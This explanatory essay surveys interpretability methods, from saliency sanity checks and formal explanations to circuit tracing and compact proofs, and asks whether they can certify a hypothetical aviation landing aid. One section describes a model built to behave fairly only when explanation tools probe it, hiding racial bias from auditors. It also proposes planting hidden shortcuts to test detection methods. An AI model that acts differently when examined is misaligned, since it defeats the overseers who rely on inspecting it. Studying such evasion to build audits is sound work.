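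*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports a shortcut that nobody had planted, in networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did very well on new images from the sources that had supplied the training data, but much worse on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the lettering that radiographers add to an image. Such markings differ between hospitals, so they can reveal where an image came from, and in the training data the source was a good guide to the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to check that these features affected the output.

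The strongest evidence in that case came from the other hospitals' images and the edits. The maps helped identify which edits to try, and they don't need to be fully reliable for that. Maps can also be too vague to show what the network is using. Fresz and colleagues note that a highlighted area doesn't show whether the network uses an object's shape or its texture.

In an interview study, experts saw low potential for explanation methods to give assurances about safety. Many practitioners choose SHAP because it is free and easy to use, but the experts knew of the published criticisms of it and were sceptical of its reliability.

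### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map cannot explain what a trained network has learned if it would look the same for an untrained one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea. First, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made a new map at each stage. Their largest network, the image classifier Inception v3, took 17 stages. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should look very different from those of a properly trained network.

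Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and so did the maps from combining it with Grad-CAM.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, but the correlation between the old and new scores, with their signs included, fell to zero almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. An engineer who sees the landing pad neatly outlined in such a map may conclude that the network is relying on the landing pad.

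Later work disputed how much these tests prove about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the results. It used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that the network had learned to use, and both passed the tests. The paper still accepts that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the weights changed the output of every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP.

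A certifier could reasonably require these tests, because they are easy to run and failure on the applicant's own network is a good reason to reject the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts them for networks that locate objects in a picture. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. The map could still mislead, as the conditional Shapley values for the landing aid do even though they also depend on the network.

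### Explanations that hide a biased model

LIME and SHAP analyze a network by running it on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a model that predicted from race whether a defendant would reoffend, and wrapped it in a second program trained to tell real records from the artificial ones these methods generate. The wrapped model used race for real records and switched to a harmless rule based on an unrelated feature for artificial ones. LIME then ranked the unrelated feature as the most important, though the model still discriminated by race on real records. SHAP was harder to fool but still vulnerable.

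An applicant could do the same with the landing aid. The system would rely on the windsock in real pictures and switch to the circle whenever it detected a blanked-out patch. LIME would identify the circle as decisive, and the certifier could not tell from this result that anything was wrong.

Deliberate fraud is probably the lesser worry in aviation, where applicants depend on the regulator's trust, but the same failure can happen by accident. A network that never saw blanked-out patches in training may respond to them in ways that have little to do with how it handles real pictures.

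### Correct scores that disagree

Two attribution methods can rank features differently and both be right, even for a model simple enough to need no explanation. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5, gradient saliency gives scores of 2 and 1, ranking x₁ first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 2 and 5, ranking x₂ first. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to each input, while Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the output at this input and the output at the baseline among the features.

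Nobody can check attribution scores for a real network against a simple formula. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna, Han and colleagues, reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often came across explanations that disagreed. It also compares six methods on tables, text and images, measuring how far they agree on which features matter most, in what order, and whether each feature raises or lowers the output. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners mostly resolved the disagreements with rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

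This also lets a dishonest applicant run several methods and submit the most reassuring map. A certifier could prevent that by fixing the method, the baseline and the other settings in advance. But first the certifier has to decide what the scores are supposed to establish, because a method suited to one question may be useless for another.

### When the scores are no better than guessing

Engineers usually want to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible models, a large family of methods cannot reliably answer this. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and the proof uses two properties they share:

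- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

People often cite these properties as reasons to trust the methods. Completeness alone is enough to show the problem with this, using models with a single input x. All three models below output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input of interest, x = 1.

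| Model | Integrated Gradients score | Gradient at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 0 | None |
| Rises steadily | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily | 1 | −2 | Output falls |

A score of 1 can occur with any of the three effects, because the score also depends on how the model behaves far from the input. The gradient differs between the models, but it describes only the effect of small changes to the input.

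The general theorem treats the engineer as someone running a test. Suppose the question is whether the output depends on a certain feature near a given input. Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects a dependence that exists, and specificity the probability that it correctly reports none. Both refer to the worst case among the models the engineer considers possible. For any test that uses only complete and linear scores:

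sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Random guessing already achieves 1. The theorem assumes that the models can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as networks of ordinary size can, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.

The failures in a worst-case proof may not occur in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and computed attribution scores for 20 examples per network. To measure each network's actual behavior, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to random guessing.

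The image result is less damaging for certification than it looks, because these experiments treated each pixel as a feature, while a certifier wants to know about whole objects such as a windsock. But the theorem extends to groups of features, so grouping the pixels does not avoid the problem in general.

The practical danger is that people read too much into a score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. In general, neither a zero nor a positive score supports this kind of conclusion about a feature's effect.

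They recommend a more direct approach, which is to define the question and then run the model on many changed inputs. They consider models whose output changes no faster than their input. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, n random trials find such an effect with a probability of at least:

1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

If each trial has a 0.4 chance of success, five trials give a 92% chance of at least one success. For ten pixels that can change together, the chance per trial falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000, and a 90% chance of at least one success takes roughly 20,000 trials. By the same reasoning, a windsock covering 50 pixels would take more than 10²⁰ trials. An engineer who already suspects the windsock can remove it from the picture and run the network once.

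### Explanations that come with a proof

Work published in 2025 and 2026 has made progress by narrowing the problem and proving the results. These methods look for a sufficient set of features rather than scoring each one. As long as the features in the set keep their values, no permitted change to the others can alter the network's answer. Researchers call such a set an abductive or formal explanation. The whole image is always sufficient but explains nothing, so the methods look for a minimal set, which loses the guarantee if any feature is dropped. A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest possible one, which is harder to find.

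*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) describes the standard search for an explanation. The search starts with all the features in the explanation and tries leaving each one free to vary, one at a time. Each time, a verifier (a program that can prove a property for every input in a set) checks whether the network's answer could now change. If it could, the feature goes back into the explanation; otherwise it stays free.

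In one small example, a network receives the inputs (0, 1, 1) and gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. If the first input can take any value from 0 to 1, class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 scores higher in every case, so the explanation does not need the first input. It does not need the second either, so the third input alone is the explanation.

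Faster methods that rely on sampling rarely meet this standard. Bassan and colleagues tested two of them, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three collections. At best, 25% of the sets they produced were sufficient, and on one collection none of the SIS sets were.

Proving that a set of features is sufficient for a network's decision takes time. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that each check is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Bassan and colleagues found that the standard search took an average of about three and a half minutes for an image of a handwritten digit and six and a half hours for a traffic sign. They cut these times by 41% and 56%, respectively, by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original's output, so a set sufficient for the smaller network is also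 sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too crude to show whether a set is sufficient, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) releases many pixels at once. This is risky because two pixels can each be safe to release alone but change the answer when released together, like the windsock and the circle in the "or" network. FAME calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could shift the network toward a rival answer, and releases a batch only if the combined limits leave the original answer ahead. For one traffic-sign network, it found a sufficient set of 322 features in about 7 seconds, compared with 338 in 185 seconds for the leading earlier method, VeriX+. FAME was faster on all four networks in the main comparison and found smaller sets on three of them. On the fourth, its sets averaged 333 features,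 compared with 313 for VeriX+. FAME's quick version doesn't guarantee that a set is minimal.

These networks are tiny by current standards. One of the digit classifiers has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The largest network, ResNet-2B, sorts 32 × 32 pixel images into ten categories and, judging by its dimensions, has a little over 100,000 weights. Boumazouza and colleagues believe theirs are the first formal explanations for a network this complex.

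Verifiers themselves can handle much larger networks. The experiments in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) included image networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. But the standard search needs one check per pixel, so a one-megapixel image would take a million checks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that even a single check remains a significant challenge for transformers, the type of network behind language models.

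Formal explanations correct some of the earlier faults. For the network that reads only the windsock, the minimal set is the windsock alone, even if a circle always appears beside it. A hidden switch like the one Slack and colleagues built would not defeat the proof, as long as the verifier receives the whole system, including the switch.

The guarantee holds only for the permitted changes, which are usually very small. In the traffic-sign experiments with FAME, each released pixel could change by only 0.01, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Removing a windsock from a picture changes the pixels far more than that, so such a proof doesn't cover the rooftop pads.

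Even with larger changes, a proof covers one picture and may give only one of several sufficient sets. If a picture given to the "or" network contains both a windsock and a circle, either is sufficient, and the search returns whichever one it does not release. A certifier could receive a correct proof that the painted circle was enough for the answer "pad" without learning that the network would also answer "pad" for a windsock beside a motorway.

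## Reverse-engineering the network's computation

A proof that the windsock alone is enough for the answer "pad" doesn't show how the network gets from the picture to that answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the closest candidate for explaining this process, because it tries to identify the internal features and steps by which a network computes its outputs. In the landing aid, engineers would hope to find an internal value that rises whenever a windsock is in view, trace how it affects the score for "pad", and show that nothing else affects that score.

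Researchers usually start by splitting the network's internal activity into features that people can recognise. They then link the features into a circuit, a part of the network they believe produces a certain behaviour, and test the circuit by changing its parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a list of features isn't enough because it describes each layer's activity in isolation, while behaviour comes from components acting together across layers.

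### Why single neurons mislead

Researchers have found individual neurons in vision networks that seem to represent meaningful visual concepts, and have traced circuits between them. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

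If a layer of the landing aid has only two internal values to represent three objects, it can give each object its own direction in a plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart.

| Objects in view | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Windsock | 1 | 0 |
| Circle | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Fence | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who looks at only the first value can't tell a circle from a fence. With both values, the engineer can identify any object that appears alone, but when all three appear, their effects on the values cancel out and the layer seems to have detected nothing. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

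Sparse autoencoders use this fact to separate the concepts again. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the recorded activity x of one layer. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the loss that training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activity, so the first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in z, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. In the example, a sparse autoencoder could learn the three directions and output one number each for the windsock, the circle and the fence. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

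This method raised high hopes for safety. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes "enumerative safety" as an ambitious dream in the field. Researchers would list all of a model's features, use them to explain its computation, and so guarantee that it will not behave dangerously. This would give a certifier the global explanation needed to rule out dormant faults.

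A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the network computed it. A transcoder instead learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Like a sparse autoencoder's loss, its loss combines a reconstruction error, here summed over the layers, with a penalty for active features.

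### A circuit in a vision network

Most systems now up for certification interpret images. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in four small image networks. One was trained on TaxiNet, a set of images for guiding an aircraft along a taxiway. In that network, they treated the convolutional filters, which detect patterns, as the components.

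The standard search tries removing filters one at a time, much as the search for a sufficient set of features frees pixels. It sets a filter's output to zero, runs the network on sample pictures, and discards the filter if the scores stay within a chosen tolerance of the originals. For TaxiNet, the search took about a hundredth of a second and kept about six filters.

Those six filters reproduce the network's answers on the sampled pictures, but usually not on pictures that differ slightly. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to check whether each circuit would still agree with the whole network after any small change to the pictures. Only 9.5% of the TaxiNet circuits passed. They then repeated the search with the verifier checking every removal, so every resulting circuit was guaranteed to pass. The verified TaxiNet circuits had only about one more filter on average than the earlier ones.

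| Pictures | Components in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that passed | Components in verified circuit | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

Setting a filter's output to zero is also a questionable way to remove the filter, because the output may never be zero in normal use. Some researchers use the filter's average output instead. Hadad and colleagues tested circuits found by each method, letting the excluded filters take any values they could produce over a continuous range of pictures. For TaxiNet, 57.1% of the circuits found with zeros and 63.3% of those found with averages still matched the network. A verified search again raised the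 match rate to 100%, but for the everyday objects it took 90 minutes per circuit and kept about 66 filters.

These circuits show which filters are enough to reproduce an answer, but not what those filters detect. Seven filters that reproduce a taxiing network's output might respond to the painted centreline or to the edge of the tarmac. Someone still has to determine what the filters respond to before a certifier can use the circuit to look for shortcuts.

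### From Dallas to Austin

The best-documented circuits whose parts have meanings come from language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. When they gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it correctly supplied "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities.

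To find out, they drew an attribution graph. Each feature that is active on the prompt becomes a node, and an arrow from feature s to feature t has the value:

arrow = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its input, and the feature becomes active if that input passes a threshold. For example, a "Texas" feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature adds 2 to the second feature's input. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program removes the least influential parts, and researchers group features with related meanings by hand.

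The simplified graph had two routes that met at the answer. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features then both promoted "Austin". The graph also had a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used the two-step reasoning and the memorised link at the same time.

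Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features by suppressing the "Dallas" features, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, because the proposed mechanism predicts a particular wrong answer and the model gives it.

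Some results of such a test are uninformative. The researchers intervene by holding the activity of a range of layers at altered values, which forces some of the effects inside that range to agree with the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output. An engineer could test the landing aid the same way, by suppressing its windsock feature without changing the picture and watching the score for "pad".

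### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call their case studies existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in a particular context. They say the mechanism probably operates in other contexts too, but they cannot guarantee that.

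Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely a transcoder can imitate a model. Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer language model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per word or word fragment, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used 30 million features, with 235 active at a time, and the error was 21.7%.

A replacement model, with the transcoder in place of the corresponding layers of the 18-layer model, chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones on which it was more than 80% confident, so the figure could be higher on ordinary text. Still, an explanation that gives the wrong output on half of these prompts would be a poor basis for a certificate.

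The attribution graphs avoid this mismatch by adding the missing activity back as "error nodes". The corrected model then matches the original exactly on the prompt in question, but the correction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence for the explanation. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace where its activity came from.

Error nodes can hide the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku refusing a malware request written in jumbled capital letters. They could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the jumbled text were error nodes. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. This is a serious weakness for certification because the account is likely to be least complete on the unusual inputs where unintended behaviour may be hidden.

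The transcoder may also compute the right values in a different way from the model. In the graphs, the estimated influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original model, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

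The graphs also do not explain the model's attention patterns. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between words, and it is sometimes the most important part of the computation. In one example, the model was given three options for the year the Second World War ended, and it picked the letter next to 1945. The graph showed a feature for the correct option leading to that letter, but not how the model had found the correct option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

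Even a feature that the method captures can be mislabeled. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that they had misread some features from examples alone. They had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Engineers cannot plot a feature's activity on every picture that might contain a landing pad, so a similar mistake could remain in the explanation they submit.

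Anthropic has since released the tools publicly. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs they produce "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

A different method, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues, looks for concepts that a language model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it averages how a small change in the layer's activity h_ℓ would alter the final layer at the current word and later ones, over 1,000 prompts:

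J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying the layer's activity by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens gives engineers a quick view of some intermediate steps, but it is approximate and essentially limited to concepts that fit in a single word or word fragment. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Anthropic says the representations the lens finds are not involved in most of what the model does, such as recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. The lens would also be hard to apply to a landing aid because it relies on a vocabulary of output words.

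### When several circuits fit

Even a circuit that reproduces a network perfectly need not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1. Suppose x₁ is 1 if a windsock is in view and x₂ is 1 if a circle is. The network combines six parts with the operation ⊕, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

output = x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₂)

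Anything combined with itself gives 0, so most of this cancels and the output is always x₂. The first part alone is a perfect circuit, which would mean the network looks only for the circle. The second and fourth parts together, x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), are also a perfect circuit, which would mean the network uses the windsock. Neither circuit works if a part is removed. Intervening on the parts one by one does not show which explanation is correct either, because reversing any of the six reverses the output.

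The ambiguity is harmless for a certifier here, because anyone can check all four inputs and see that the windsock never affects the answer. It becomes dangerous when two circuits give the same answer for every picture the engineers studied but would differ on a rooftop.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that each step of the method can produce more than one answer. Several circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour without error, and a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. Researchers who start from a proposed algorithm and look for it inside the network can find several algorithms that match perfectly, and several places in the network where the same algorithm fits. A perfect score on these tests therefore does not show that an applicant has found the only explanation.

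The features also depend on choices unrelated to the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random initial weights. With 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not an exhaustive list of what the model uses. If they are right, enumerative safety cannot be based on one such list.

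Researchers can also find convincing features in a network that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested attribution methods on networks with random weights, and the same control is useful for testing features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that common automatic scores for how interpretable features are do not separate trained networks from random ones. A high score for the landing aid's features would therefore not be enough to show that they reflect anything the network learned.

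*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) proposes using a sparse autoencoder to build a stand-in for the frozen language model and deriving a certificate from the stand-in's predictions. This could limit how far the stand-in's outputs differ from the model's, but it would establish only behavioural faithfulness.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A more demanding test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny networks, built like language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has 8,320 weights. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to test every one, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

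The network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, almost regardless of the order of the list, then copies the number it attends to most. Given 12, 40, 41 and 7, it puts roughly 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40, so it answers 41.

Gross and colleagues used this account to prove a minimum accuracy without trying every input. They assumed the worst possible value for anything the account left unexplained. One proof relies on the way attention averages its inputs. If a network is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence of four, so there are far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs rely on more of the account.

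| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the link between a number's size and its attention | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding uneven terms | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs replace parts of the real computation with a simplified account and must allow for the worst possible difference between the two. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter when the network fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. Researchers can use this to grade explanations without relying on whether anyone finds them convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method because it rewards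 accuracy and simplicity.

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to using such proofs on larger networks. If each of ten layers could at most double an error from the layer before, a proof would have to allow for the error growing 1,024-fold, even if in practice the errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues had this problem within a single attention layer. When they simplified each of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up.

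A follow-up used proofs to choose between rival explanations, which the toy network's perfect circuits had given no way to do. Two earlier teams had studied small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and had described different algorithms. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found internal structure that both teams had missed. A proof based on their account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on this task, and ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier account alone.

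Extending this to features from larger models is still mostly theoretical. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but finds features across several layers. The paper notes that one source of error is several features acting on the same neuron, and it proposes a way to measure this.

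A 95% guarantee falls far short of one failure in a billion hours. A perception network also has no complete specification to prove, unlike a network that picks the largest of four numbers. For the landing aid, engineers might do better to try to prove a narrower claim, such as that the windsock feature's activity can never change the answer by itself. They would still need to know that the feature captures everything in the network that responds to windsocks.

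### What a certifier could use now

A certifier can already use a circuit to decide what to test. If engineers find a windsock feature and the score for "pad" drops when they suppress it, they know to test the network on a pad without a windsock. The certifier can rely on the result of that test whether or not the rest of the circuit is right.

If an applicant does not find a feature, a certifier cannot yet safely conclude that the network lacks it. Suppose the applicant reports finding a circle feature and no windsock feature. The transcoder may have missed the windsock, or its effect may be in the error nodes. Another training run might have produced different features, and the network may have a response that the engineers' chosen pictures did not trigger. A certifier therefore learns little from the report about what else could affect the answer.

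Before relying on such a report, a certifier should check that the method can find faults planted by someone else. An independent team could train copies of the landing aid with hidden shortcuts, including some that only a rare pattern triggers, and mix them with clean copies. The applicant's engineers would analyse all the copies without knowing which had shortcuts. The share of shortcuts they missed would give the certifier at least a rough error rate for the method. That rate is decisive at the highest assurance level, as calculated earlier. The applicant should also repeat the analysis with different random starting numbers and on an untrained network, and record the expected effect of each intervention before running it.

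Testing a method on planted faults can show that it often works, but not that the unexplained part of a particular network is harmless. To show that, engineers would have to prove a bound on how much that part can change the output across the whole operational design domain. The verified circuits of Hadad and colleagues provide such a bound for small networks and slight changes to selected images. Extending it beyond these cases depends on verifiers, which the researchers acknowledge are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

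## Explanations as evidence in a safety case

An explanation becomes evidence when someone uses it to support a claim. A saliency map that highlights the painted circle in one of the landing aid's pictures is some evidence about how the network judged that picture, but much weaker evidence about how it decides in general.

### The claim and its assumptions

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, set out a reusable outline for this part of a safety case. They draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that links each claim to the narrower claims and the evidence beneath it. At the top is the claim that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three narrower claims support it:

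- Right method: the explanation covers the right thing and is faithful enough to the model.
- Right context: it reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
- Right format: those people can understand it.

Developers can check the context and the format by watching people use the explanations, but faithfulness is harder to check. Ward and Habli cite three ways an explanation can mislead even though it closely reproduces the model's outputs. Safety engineers call these defeaters, meaning problems that, if present, stop the evidence from supporting the claim. The table applies the three to the landing aid and adds a test for each.

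| Defeater | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation does not capture causes | The map highlights the circle, but the network uses the windsock beside it | Cover each object in turn and run the network again |
| Several different explanations fit equally well | A circle circuit and a windsock circuit both reproduce every answer | Find pictures on which the two would disagree |
| The explanation changes when the input barely does | Brightening the picture slightly moves the highlight to the fence, though the answer stays the same | Repeat the analysis on slightly altered copies |

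Ward and Habli apply their outline to a system from the AI company DeepMind that looks for eye disease. One network labels the types of tissue in a scan of the retina, and a second network uses the labelled map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Doctors work in much the same order, so they can follow the system's logic. Ward and Habli call this explanation faithful by definition, because it describes the system's actual two-step structure.

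That is true, but it covers only the order of the steps. A doctor can compare the map with the scan and catch mislabelled tissue. Nobody has explained how either network reaches its output, and the second could still base a referral on an irrelevant detail of the map.

The outline also does not establish that a system is safe. The explanation "It brakes only when the dashboard light is on" could satisfy every claim in the outline, since it is faithful, timely and easy to understand. The safety case must also show why the behaviour the explanation reveals is acceptable. Ward and Habli intend their outline as one part of a wider case, and they ask developers to start by stating why they need an explanation. They left trials with practitioners to future work.

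### Taking patients off ventilators

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents a partial safety argument for a network that advises when to take a patient off a ventilator. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long puts the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The network uses 25 features of an intensive-care record, such as heart rate and ventilator settings, to predict whether the patient will be ready within the next hour. The safety requirement is that this prediction is timely.

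Jia and colleagues trained six kinds of model on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. They scored each on how well it separated the two groups of patients, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A convolutional network scored 0.923. The best of the readable models, logistic regression, scored 0.827, and a decision tree scored 0.808. The researchers chose the network for its performance and explained it afterwards. There is some doubt about the comparison because the rival models may not have had the best settings. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored only 0.748, although it usually does at least as well as a single tree.

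#### Which training records did harm

Jia and colleagues used the first explanation method to help decide which patients to train on. Some patients in the database had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too soon. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient for whom the two networks gave different advice. The network trained without them correctly advised keeping the tube in.

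They then estimated how each training record had affected the prediction for this patient. An influence function approximates how much the loss L on the test patient would rise if a training record z counted slightly more:

influence of z = −∇L(test patient)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The two gradients measure how each loss changes with the network's weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, determines how far the weights would move. A positive result means the record made this prediction worse. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients who had needed the tube again, so Jia and colleagues left all such patients out of the training data.

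This is weak support for the decision, because it comes from one test patient and the two networks barely differed in overall accuracy. Intensive care units will also keep admitting patients of the excluded kind, and the network will have to produce recommendations for them without having been trained on any.

#### What the network relies on

To find out which features mattered, Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method. It compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, and passes the differences back to the inputs as scores. The reference was an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value of every feature. The features with the highest average scores across the dataset were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero.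 The ranking agreed with a published checklist and with the views of clinicians the researchers consulted.

This agreement shows that the ranking is plausible. The argument supports DeepLIFT as a reasonable choice, mainly because it handles saturated scores, but includes no test of whether its ranking is faithful for this network.

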